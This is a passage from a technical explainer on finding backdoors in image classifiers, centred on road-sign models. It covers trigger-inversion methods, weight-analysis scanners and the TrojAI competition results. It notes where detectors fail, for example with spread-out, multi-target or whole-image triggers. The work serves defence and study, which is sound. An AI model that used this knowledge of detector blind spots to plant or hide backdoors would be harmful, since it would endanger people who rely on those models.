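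The other five backdoored models recognised handwritten digits or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the real target along with 23 classes that were not targets.

In two face models that another team had backdoored by a different technique, the recovered patterns were much smaller than the original triggers and in a different place. One had an L1 norm of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. A recovered trigger can therefore activate the backdoor but look nothing like the sticker an investigator should look for on the road.

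Six pairs of models are enough to show that the method can work but too few to estimate how often it fails. Wang and colleagues also ran the search on the training images, which a buyer would not have, though they report similar results with test images.

### Tests on other networks

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested Neural Cleanse on larger networks, with triggers that met all of its assumptions. The triggers were fixed, covered only 3.5% of the image and worked on every class. Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of each of four networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10.

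The method distinguished the two versions in only one of the eight pairs, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, it flagged both versions of two networks and neither version of the other two. In the deeper networks, the recovered patterns looked less like the trigger and more like features of the target class.

Abad and colleagues also found varied results in *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (not the similarly titled 2025 review of defences). They put a green patch covering 8% of the image in the centre of CIFAR-10 photographs. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor and its target in two of four architectures, found the backdoor but identified the wrong target in the third, and missed the backdoor in the fourth.

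*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two ways the search can go wrong. It can miss a planted patch by stopping at a local minimum, a pattern that no small change improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. It can also find a natural trigger. On CIFAR-10, the search produced a shape resembling an aeroplane, which made a model predict "airplane" although nobody had poisoned that class.

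These re-tests used few models for each combination of network and trigger. The search is also sensitive to its settings, so better settings might have avoided some of the failures. But a buyer has to choose them without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### Large triggers and several targets

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Wang and colleagues tested how small it must be by enlarging the white square on GTSRB images from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. When the square was larger than 14 by 14, or about 19% of the image, the mask for the target class was no longer unusually small and its anomaly index fell below 2.

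The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for the digit model but 39% for the model with 1,283 faces. Wang and colleagues explain that a clean class needs a larger mask in a model with many classes, because one pattern has to override more kinds of image. A large trigger is therefore still noticeably smaller than the masks for clean classes.

The assumption is less reasonable for a faint pattern spread over the whole picture than for a solid sticker, because people would notice a sticker that covers a fifth of a road sign.

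The anomaly index also depends on most classes not being targets. In the seven-class example, suppose the attacker had planted backdoors for three classes, and the mask sizes were 15, 16, 17, 58, 60, 61 and 64. The median would still be 58, but the MAD would double to 6 and the index of the smallest mask would fall from 9.7 to 4.8. In the experiments on GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own triggers.

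In those models, the search still recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class, and the masks for those classes were all smaller than the masks for clean classes. Only the comparison failed, so a developer who looked at the recovered patterns could still have become suspicious.

The anomaly index cannot detect a backdoor in a model with only two classes. Qiu and colleagues proved that it equals 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, for any two unequal mask sizes. If the sizes are 15 and 60, for example, the median is 37.5 and both are 22.5 away from it, so the MAD is also 22.5. Neural Cleanse would therefore pass any backdoored model that only decides whether a pedestrian is present.

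When several triggers lead to the same target class, one search may not find them all. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in a GTSRB model, each a white square in a different position, and one search found only one of them. Finding one trigger is enough to reject the model, but a developer who wants to repair it has to keep searching after removing the first.

A trigger may also consist of several elements. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that Neural Cleanse and its extensions have significant difficulty with such composite triggers, probably because one element alone has little effect on the model's output, so the gradient does little to guide the search.

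### Backdoors that affect one source class

The BadNets backdoor worked only on stop signs. Neural Cleanse, as described so far, looks for a pattern that works on images of every class. A sticker that doesn't change how the network classifies a warning sign is not such a pattern, so the search has to find a larger one, and the target class may no longer stand out.

Wang and colleagues suggested running a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, using only images of the source class. They tried this on a digit classifier with a backdoor for one pair and found the backdoor. However, the method requires many more searches, because a model with *N* classes has *N*(*N* − 1) pairs. A model that recognizes 43 kinds of sign would need 1,806 searches instead of 43.

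*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen et al., 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class TrojAI model within 15 hours. Continuing only with the classes that look most promising early in the search saves time, but it often drops the real target class. In the paper's tests on TrojAI models, about half of which were backdoored, this shortcut gave the right verdict only 58% of the time.

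#### ABS

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), another method from 2019, avoids searching every pair by looking for suspicious neurons first. It assumes that one neuron or a small group carries the backdoor, much like the groups in the BadNets sign model that responded only to the trigger. Qiu and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Run clean images through the network and change the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed.
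2. Record how the output for each class responds. A neuron is a candidate if some range of its activation sharply raises the output for one class.
3. Keep the ten strongest candidates and search, for each, for an image pattern that activates it.
4. Test the patterns on other clean images. The published code flags the model if a pattern has an attack success rate above 88%.

The number of searches no longer depends on the number of classes, and the method can find backdoors that affect one source class as well as those that affect all of them. But it fails if the neuron that carries the backdoor is not among the ten. Shen and colleagues give an example from TrojAI in which that neuron ranked 134th.

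The backdoor may also have no such neuron. Qiu and colleagues tested ABS on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 models trained with different shares of poisoned images. When 11% of the training images carried the trigger, the attack success rate was over 99%, but ABS gave the models scores close to those of clean models and did not flag them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a lower share of poisoned images changes each neuron less and spreads the backdoor over many neurons.

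This is a serious weakness because attackers often use far less poison than 11%. When an attack was designed to spread the backdoor across the network, ABS failed to detect it in any of the four models tested, two of which were trained on GTSRB.

ABS did much better in another of Shen and colleagues' experiments, which used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. It judged every model correctly, but took about four and a half days per model when the backdoor affected a single source class.

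#### K-Arm

Shen and colleagues' own method, K-Arm, still searches for a mask and pattern but divides the computing time differently. It is named after the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" is one possible backdoor, defined by either a target class alone or a pair of source and target classes. A model with *N* classes has *N* + *N*(*N* − 1) = *N*² arms, or 1,849 for GTSRB.

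K-Arm first runs every arm for two short rounds. After that it chooses one arm at a time. It picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise takes the arm with the highest value of

*r*/*c* + β/|*m*|

where *r* is the amount by which the mask has shrunk so far, *c* is the computing time spent on that arm, |*m*| is the present size of the mask and β is a constant. The first term favours arms that are making quick progress. The second becomes more important later, when progress slows and the small masks deserve the remaining time. The random choices give a neglected arm another chance.

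Results on backdoored TrojAI models show why this helps. After the first two rounds, the real target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of the models. That share eventually rose to about 90%, so the smallest mask still belonged to the wrong class in roughly one model in ten.

K-Arm can discard unlikely arms before running them. Training on poisoned images leads the model to associate ordinary features of other classes with the target, so the target tends to score fairly high even on clean images. For backdoors that work on every class, K-Arm keeps only the classes that rank in the top quarter of the model's outputs on at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet models, this reduced 1,000 arms to 20 with no loss of accuracy. An attack that suppressed these scores lowered K-Arm's detection rate on ten CIFAR-10 models from 100% to 40%, but also reduced the models' clean accuracy from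 80.0% to 65.5%.

K-Arm also replaces the comparison between classes with a fixed threshold, flagging a model if its smallest mask is below that size, so several target classes should not hide one another. The threshold has to suit the images, and Shen and colleagues used 300 for TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet. For pairs of classes, K-Arm also searches in the opposite direction, because a natural trigger between two similar signs usually works both ways.

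| TrojAI models | Neural Cleanse: seconds per model | ABS: seconds per model | K-Arm: seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 624 | 543 | 276 |
| Round 2 | over 30,000 | 1,527 | 341 |
| Round 3 | over 30,000 | 1,435 | 291 |
| Round 4 | over 30,000 | 525 | 204 |

The K-Arm team later reported a saving of 62% to 99% over the two older methods, though it was closer to half in the first round, where the models had only five classes. K-Arm also ranked backdoored models above clean ones more reliably than either older method in all the rounds they completed.

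### Triggers that change the whole image

A mask and a pattern describe a sticker well, but not a colour filter, which changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the original image. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) distinguishes input-space triggers, such as a white patch, from feature-space triggers, which apply a more complex transformation to the image. *DeBackdoor* (2025) also describes triggers that differ from one image to the next.

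Neural Cleanse puts the same mask at the same pixels of every image, but some triggers in the TrojAI models work only at a particular place on the sign. If the sign's position varies between images, no fixed mask will be in the right place every time. This should be less of a problem in GTSRB images, which are cropped closely around the sign.

#### FeatureRE

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) proposed FeatureRE, which looks for regularity in the activations instead of the pixels. A yellow tint changes the pixels of a bright sign and a dark one differently, but the neurons that respond to the tint should behave alike in both cases. FeatureRE therefore assumes that a trigger sets a small group of activations to nearly the same values whatever else the image contains.

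The method cuts the network in two after its last convolutional layer, the last layer that still processes the image as a grid. Let *a* be the activations of a clean image at the cut and let *B* be the remainder of the network. A mask *m* selects some of the activations, and *v* holds the values that the trigger gives them. FeatureRE minimises

ℓ(*t*, *B*((1 − *m*) · *a* + *m* · *v*))

This resembles the Neural Cleanse formula, with activations in place of pixels. Activations have no natural limits, however, and the search could settle on values that no image would ever produce. To prevent this, FeatureRE trains a second small network, *F*, that alters images, and takes *v* from the average activations of the altered images. The search must satisfy three conditions:

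- The images altered by *F* stay close to the originals.
- The selected activations vary little from one altered image to another.
- The mask selects at most 5% of the activations.

FeatureRE searches for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes. It flags the model as backdoored if a reconstructed trigger makes the model classify more than 80% of clean images as the target class.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with earlier methods on models with several types of trigger. They gave each method ten clean images per class. The table shows how many backdoored models three of the methods detected.

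| Trigger and dataset | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Colour filter, CIFAR-10 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Slight warping, CIFAR-10 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Different pattern for each image, CIFAR-10 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Slight warping, GTSRB | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

K-Arm found every patch but no colour filters. This confirms its stated limit, which is that it was not meant to find filters or other large triggers. FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in each CIFAR-10 test and none of the ten clean GTSRB models. ABS and K-Arm raised no false alarms in any of these tests.

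The result for trigger patterns that differ between images appears to conflict with the K-Arm paper. Shen and colleagues report detecting all four models with such triggers on GTSRB and all four on CIFAR-10, with no false alarms. They used the preliminary check of the model's outputs, with a threshold set for this experiment, rather than a recovered trigger. The check may be useful by itself, but eight backdoored models are not much evidence.

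FeatureRE also detected nine of ten CIFAR-10 models in which the wrong label depended on the true class, so there was no single target. It needs about ten clean images per class (about 430 for GTSRB), and accuracy dropped sharply with fewer.

FeatureRE's main assumption can also fail. When an attack made the trigger's activations depend on the rest of the image, FeatureRE's accuracy on patch triggers fell from 98% to 65%, while the backdoored models' clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 87.4%. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot avoid this loss of clean accuracy, because mixing the trigger's features with those of the rest of the image makes the model worse at its ordinary task. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

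#### UNICORN

FeatureRE learns a general way of altering images. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) instead treats every trigger as a replacement of some of the image's values, once the image has been converted to a suitable form. The replaced values may be pixels, as with a sticker, or values in a frequency representation, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns. *UNICORN* searches for the mask, the pattern and the conversion together, and uses the activations to separate the trigger's effect from that of ordinary features.

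Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the patterns that UNICORN recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6%, which shows that the search can recover working triggers of many types. This success rate is not a detection rate, because a flexible search may also find patterns that work in clean models. The more kinds of change a method allows, the more it depends on its other conditions to rule out such patterns.

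### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to reduce what the defender needs. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines classifiers that an outside company has made by adapting CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to a customer's task. It requires the classifier's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which need not resemble the ones the classifier is meant for.

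For each class, *CLIP-Inspector* searches for a pattern that raises that class's score above every other class's. The pattern may cover the whole image but can change each pixel only by a limited amount, so the method assumes a faint trigger rather than a small one. It then tests whether one class is an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse does. Detection therefore still depends on the target class differing from the others.

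*InverTune* (2025) also works on CLIP and searches in the model's embedding space, where pictures and text are represented as lists of numbers. According to the paper, the method can reconstruct triggers that are scattered or that change the whole image, usually within a few hundred steps. It is designed to guide the repair of a backdoored model, so its success at reconstruction does not show how well it would distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

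*DeBackdoor* presents a method for defenders who have little data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes it as a trigger search for harsh practical constraints, and reports that it detects backdoors almost perfectly across several architectures, datasets and attacks. If that holds for road-sign models, a car maker with only a few trusted images could still check a supplier's classifier.

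## Weight analysis and the TrojAI trials on traffic-sign classifiers

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for traces of a backdoor, without running any images through the network. Unlike trigger inversion, it usually doesn't need clean images or a class-by-class search.

A single weight rarely looks suspicious, so most methods learn from examples. A developer collects many models, labels each one as clean or backdoored, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The method assumes that a backdoor in a new model leaves traces in the weights similar to those in the collection's backdoored models.

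### Statistics of the weights

The simplest scanners of this type summarise each layer with a few numbers, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its weights. Many also use singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of backdoored models. Once trained, it can classify a new model very quickly.

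Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as the models grew, in tests with a fixed dataset and type of trigger. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, while a small one needs larger changes to individual weights. However, the models also differed in ways other than size. A larger network also produces more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn which ones matter.

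### Why neuron order has to be factored out

Two networks can behave identically and still have different weights in every position. Suppose one neuron in a hidden layer responds to red borders and another to white lettering. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the network's output for any image.

For a network with one hidden layer, let *W* and *b* be the weights and constants that produce the hidden activations, and *V* the weights that turn those activations into outputs. A permutation matrix *P* reorders the neurons, and its transpose *P*ᵀ restores the original order. Because φ acts on each neuron separately,

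*VP*ᵀφ(*PWx* + *Pb*) = *V*φ(*Wx* + *b*)

The neurons in a layer of only ten can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and training from random initial weights leads to an arbitrary one. The weight in row 3, column 17 of one model therefore has no particular connection with the weight in the same position in another, so a classifier that compares weights position by position would be comparing unrelated numbers. An attacker could also shuffle the neurons deliberately.

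Averages, histograms and singular values avoid this problem because they don't depend on the order. Sorting the weights in each layer by size also avoids it, since (0.4, −0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.4, 0.9). Sorting keeps every value but loses information about which neurons each weight connects.

A third solution is to build a classifier that must give the same answer for every order. The research institute SRI, one of the TrojAI teams, worked out what this requires. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, any such function with terms up to the second power has the form

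*f*(*x*) = *a* + *b*Σ*x*ᵢ + (*c*₀ − *c*₁)Σ*x*ᵢ² + *c*₁(Σ*x*ᵢ)²

where *a*, *b*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are numbers that the classifier learns. It has only these four numbers to learn, however many inputs there are. By SRI's count, a function without this restriction would need *n*² + *n* + 1, or 10,101 for 100 inputs. Having fewer numbers to learn is useful when each training example is an entire neural network. SRI's classifiers stack layers built on the same principle, so they can represent more complex functions.

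### Linear classifiers on the weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) takes a more direct approach, using the weights themselves instead of summaries. Let θ be the list of all the weights in a model. The classifier estimates the probability of a backdoor as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c*·θ + *d*))

where *c* holds one coefficient for each weight and *d* is a constant. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the full procedure is as follows:

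1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, such as the public network from which the models were developed. The remainder shows what later training changed.
2. Rescale the weights so that layers with large values do not dominate.
3. Sort the weights within each block if the neurons may be in different orders.
4. Keep the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models.
5. Within those blocks, measure how well each weight separates the two groups by itself, and keep the best 1,000.
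6. Fit the logistic regression to the selected weights.

In the fifth step, the method ranks each weight by how far its ROC-AUC is from 0.5. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because the classifier can reverse its sign. With millions of weights and only a few hundred models, some weights will separate the training models by chance, so the classifier has to be tested on held-out models.

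The reference model and sorting are optional, and whether sorting helps depends on the models' initial weights. The table compares the two versions on models from TrojAI and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate public competition. The TrojAI models typically started as public, pre-trained networks, while the Challenge models started with random weights.

| Images and network | Usual starting point | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
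|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB road signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI signs, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI signs, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI signs, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

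On the GTSRB models, the unsorted classifier did no better than guessing. Models that start from the same pre-trained network keep their neurons in roughly the same order, so sorting the neurons discards useful information. It is unclear how much this hurts detection, because the sorted version scored 0.99 on the TrojAI sign models as a whole in a separate set of results from the same report. The scores for the other competition are also uncertain, because each trial tested the classifier on only 25 of the 250 labelled models for each task.

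### TrojAI as an experiment

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran TrojAI as a series of competitions. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the teams' results appeared on a public leaderboard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) lists NIST's two tasks as building reference datasets and testing scanners on models hidden from the competitors.

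Each of the main image-classification rounds had three sets of models. Teams received a labelled public set for developing their scanners, then submitted the scanners to NIST, which ran them without internet access on a hidden test set. Because teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, they might gradually have tuned their scanners to the test set. NIST kept a third, holdout set to check for this.

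NIST's *trojan detection software challenge round 2 test dataset* contains 144 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, trained on pictures of invented traffic signs pasted onto road scenes. Using artificial images let the organisers control the sign, background, weather and trigger separately, but the images are less realistic than those a real car would record.

Many of the triggers were coloured polygons on the sign or in the background. Others were filters that changed the colours of the whole image, for example by adding a sepia tone. A model could have up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class.

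Some triggers worked only under certain conditions. For example, a polygon might work only on one class of sign, only in the bottom left of the sign, or only if it was red. To teach a model the class condition, the organisers also trained it on correctly labelled images with the polygon on the wrong class of sign, so the model had to learn the combination of sign and polygon.

The organisers first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a scanner gives a model a probability *p* of having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln *p* if the model has one and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. A scanner that always answers 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.693. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the organisers set the threshold for success at half that value, 0.3465.

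Calling a clean model backdoored with probability 0.9 gives a log loss of 2.3, while doing so with probability 0.999 gives 6.9, even though both answers lead to the same wrong decision. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting their outputs, so the organisers eventually switched to ROC-AUC.

### Results on traffic signs

The table shows the ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in each image-classification round. The Purdue group had developed K-Arm.

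| Round | Public models | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best scores in 2020 and 2021 were between 0.91 and 0.93, although the models and triggers changed from round to round. With so few test models, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance. The gap between the leading teams and Indiana is too large to be chance, so trigger inversion does not guarantee a good result. Indiana's cross-entropy in August 2020 was 6.19, far worse than if it had given every model a probability of 0.5. Its scanner ranked the models somewhat better than chance but must have given probabilities very close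 to 0 or 1 for many models it misclassified.

These scores were not necessarily the best in each round. On the first round's 100 holdout models, a team called IceTorch reached 0.97.

The leading scanners also learned from labelled models, even when they relied on trigger inversion. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, searches each model for several different compact triggers. It then passes their shape, colour and effect on the labels to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models. In SRI's experiments, its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. A score of 0.93 with about 1,000 labelled models therefore does not show how well such a scanner would do without them.

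The weight-analysis scores that Reese and colleagues report for TrojAI models come from 2022 or later. In the September 2022 sign round, they varied widely:

| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, with reference model | 0.99 |
| Linear classifier, without reference model | 0.97 |
| SRI's order-independent network, using gradients for triggered images | 0.90 |
| Trigger inversion (SRI) | 0.86 |
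| SRI's order-independent network, using histograms of the weights | 0.68 |

The histogram version may have done poorly because it summarised each layer too crudely and ignored the order of the layers. SRI wanted to use the raw weights instead, but even ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card had. The gradient version did much better, but it requires images with triggers, which a buyer would have to guess or recover first.

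The way the organisers built the models probably helped the linear classifier reach its score of 0.99, so the score may not mean that trigger inversion is unnecessary. Reese and colleagues explain that inserting backdoors into pre-trained networks changed the weights only slightly. This made weight analysis easier, because a scanner could compare each model with a common starting point. In the earlier rounds, the organisers trained the models from scratch, which favoured trigger inversion. Without weight-analysis scores for those rounds, we cannot tell which approach would have scored higher on the same models.

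### Which models were hard to judge

The test team also studied which properties of a model led scanners to misjudge it. They included only scanners that performed reasonably well, with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85. For each scanner, they fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's properties, to reproduce the scanner's results. They calculated how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions.

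The September 2022 study covered 96 scanners from six teams. The type of trigger had the largest effect on accuracy. The share of correct judgements fell by more than 20 percentage points when a backdoored model had no colour-filter trigger. The test team concluded that a filter over the whole image was easier to detect than a small, local change. K-Arm had the opposite result in the FeatureRE comparison, where it found every patch and no colour filters, but K-Arm searches for small patches, while several TrojAI teams analysed the model's weights.

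Other properties had smaller effects:

| Property of the model | Harder to judge | Easier to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sign classes | Fewer than 15: 76.2% correct | More than 15: 86.9% correct |
| Probability of fog in the images | Above 0.02: 83.9% | 0.02 or less: 86.7% |
| Probability of rain in the images | Above 0.04: 83.1% | 0.04 or less: 85.5% |

The network's architecture had little effect on scanners' accuracy on average, but a large effect for some teams. Indiana's scanners correctly classified 95.1% of the ResNet-50 models but only 67.2% of the MobileNet models. A car maker could therefore misjudge a scanner by testing it on a different architecture from the one in its cars.

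The February 2021 study covered 14 scanners from two teams, and some of its conclusions were different. Architecture and background each changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Backdoored models were harder to detect if they were less accurate on triggered images, whereas in 2022 the more accurate ones were harder to detect. One team had more trouble with models that had few classes, and the other had more trouble with models that had many.

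The share of training images with the trigger also mattered in 2021, by about eight percentage points, but the direction is unclear. According to the detailed analysis, a higher share made detection harder, but its conclusion lists a lower share as the difficult case.

These studies show associations but cannot establish causes. In the February 2021 round, the properties studied could combine in about 900 million ways, but the team had only around 300 models. The organisers also could not control several properties, including the models' accuracy. The results are more useful as a list of things to vary when testing a scanner than as rules about which models are safe.

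### From one round to the next

A scanner can do well on hidden models and still depend on features that those models share with its training set. To test this, Reese and colleagues ran scanners submitted to three of the rounds on the models from all three. Every round used traffic signs, so the task stayed the same.

| Scanners submitted for | Team | Result on that round | Result on the other two rounds |
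|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Slight success on December, poor on February |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight success on both |
| December 2020 | ARM–San Diego | Good | Poor on both |
| December 2020 | SRI | Slightly worse than ARM–San Diego | Slightly better than ARM–San Diego |
| December 2020 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Some good on August, none good on February |
| February 2021 | SRI | Good | Poor on both |
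| February 2021 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Some good on August and reasonable on December |

The Purdue–Rutgers scanners became more general over time, but most of the others lost much of their accuracy on an unfamiliar round. One difference between the rounds was adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. All 288 models in the February 2021 holdout set had this training, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, but the August 2020 models did not. Adversarial training reduces the number of patterns that work as triggers by accident, so it may change what a scanner has to look for.

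The comparison used cross-entropy, so some of the losses may have come from poorly calibrated probabilities. A scanner could rank the models in a new round well and still give all of them probabilities that were too high. But a buyer with only one model couldn't use a ranking and would have to rely on the probability itself.

The study also checked whether scanners had overfitted within a round by memorising their training models. Three early Purdue–Rutgers submissions in February 2021 did very well on the public models but poorly on both hidden sets. A later version did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones. The submissions examined did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned their scanners to the test set. Because the holdout models came from the same round, this check could not show whether a scanner would work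 on the next round's models.

A separate analysis trained a set of decision trees to combine the scores from each team's best submission. In February 2021, the combination lowered the average cross-entropy to 0.228, from 0.322 for the best single scanner. In August 2020, it was slightly worse than the best scanner, at 0.334 against 0.324. The training again required labelled models from the same round.

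The test team also tried to run the older scanners on the September 2022 models, but the scanners could not load them because the underlying software had changed.

### One unfamiliar model

The best weight-analysis scores depended on a labelled collection of similar models, which a car maker that buys a sign classifier usually doesn't have.

The car maker could build a collection by training its own clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues report that training one image-classification model took 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, a collection of 288 models, as in the September 2022 round, would take 1,440 to 2,880 hours. Fewer models may be enough in simple cases. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the sorted linear classifier scored above 0.95 after training on only 20 models. It scored up to 0.99 even when the test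 models had a different trigger from the training models.

That result is encouraging because a buyer does not know the trigger in advance. But the study used only two small networks and two triggers, and a road-sign classifier is likely to be larger. A buyer's clean set is also usually too small to train good models, so the models in the collection would have to be trained on other images, such as GTSRB. Given the cross-round results, a scanner trained on that collection may not work as well on the supplier's model.

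It would help the buyer to know how the supplier trained the model. If the supplier started from a public network, the buyer could download that network, use it as the reference model, and build the collection from it. These conditions would resemble the September 2022 round, in which the linear classifier did best. If the supplier trained from scratch, the closest evidence is the score of 0.90 on GTSRB models, which required sorting and a labelled collection.

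#### A test that needs no collection

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that compares the classes within one model. The test needs no images and uses only the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each activation entering this layer by the corresponding weight in the class's row and adds up the results. In most common networks, these activations are never negative, so a row with many large positive weights gives its class a high score for many kinds of image.

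A backdoor that works on every class has to make the network classify a stop sign, a yield sign or any other sign as a "speed limit" when the trigger is present. The sum of the weights in the "speed limit" row should therefore be unusually high.

Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, can check whether the highest sum is an outlier. It divides the gap between the highest sum and the next highest by the full range of the sums. Suppose the sums for seven classes are 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4 and 6.2. The ratio is (6.2 − 3.4) / (6.2 − 2.8), or about 0.82. The usual threshold for seven values at the 95% level is about 0.57, so the test flags the model. If the highest sum were 3.8, the ratio would be 0.40 and the model would pass.

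Fields and colleagues describe the method as highly effective across several architectures, datasets and types of trigger. However, the reasoning behind it applies to backdoors that work on every class. A backdoor that affects only stop signs, as in the BadNets experiment, is less likely to increase the weights across the whole row. Several target classes could also make one another harder to detect, as with Neural Cleanse. The normal variation between rows differs by architecture and dataset, so labelled models would still help in choosing the threshold.

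#### Evidence for a decision

Trigger inversion gives the buyer a pattern to test on clean images, but weight analysis gives only a score. A buyer who rejected a model because of that score could not show the supplier which images the model would misclassify.

Reese and colleagues suggest using a quick check of the weights to select suspicious models, then trigger inversion to confirm the result. This would save time for an organisation that screens many models. A buyer with only one model to check would save little time by skipping trigger inversion, and a clean result from the weights would be a weak reason to skip it.

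## Natural triggers and false alarms

When trigger inversion finds a pattern that controls a model's output, the buyer still does not know whether anyone planted it. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a GTSRB road-sign classifier that nobody had tampered with and found a pattern that made it assign 73.66% of images to class 38 ("keep right" in the dataset's usual numbering). After they retrained the model on correctly labeled images containing the pattern, the share fell to 0.26%.

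A scanner that looks for such patterns could well flag the original model. Whether that would be a false alarm depends on what counts as a backdoor.

### Intent, origin or behaviour

The definition of a backdoor given earlier requires that someone arranged the behaviour on purpose, but intent can't be determined from the weights. If a labelling contractor mistakenly recorded a batch of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, training on that batch would produce the same model as if an attacker had mislabelled it the same way.

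A definition based on origin would count a model as backdoored if anyone had put wrong labels or altered images into its training data. It would treat the two batches alike and would not count the "keep right" model as backdoored. A developer with good records could apply this definition, but a buyer who has only the finished model could not.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* defines a backdoor vulnerability by behaviour alone, much as software engineers define a security hole without asking who caused it. The definition has three main conditions:

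- The model is accurate on ordinary images.
- One fixed way of changing an image makes the model give most images of the source class the target label.
- A person still sees the original class after the change.

A car that reads a stop sign as "keep right" is dangerous whether the trigger was planted or arose naturally. The trigger's origin matters more for what the safety engineer does next. A planted trigger is a reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier, while a natural one may only mean that the training data was too narrow.

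Whether a weakness is natural or planted can also affect who can exploit it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone may be able to exploit a natural weakness, whereas the backdoors it describes require a secret key. Simple planted triggers don't require a key, so anyone who learned about the yellow square in the BadNets experiment could use it.

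Natural triggers may be harder to repair. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to resist the patterns a scanner had found. They then measured how large a pattern had to be to work again. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. Repairing planted triggers lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and repairing natural ones lowered it by 2.8.

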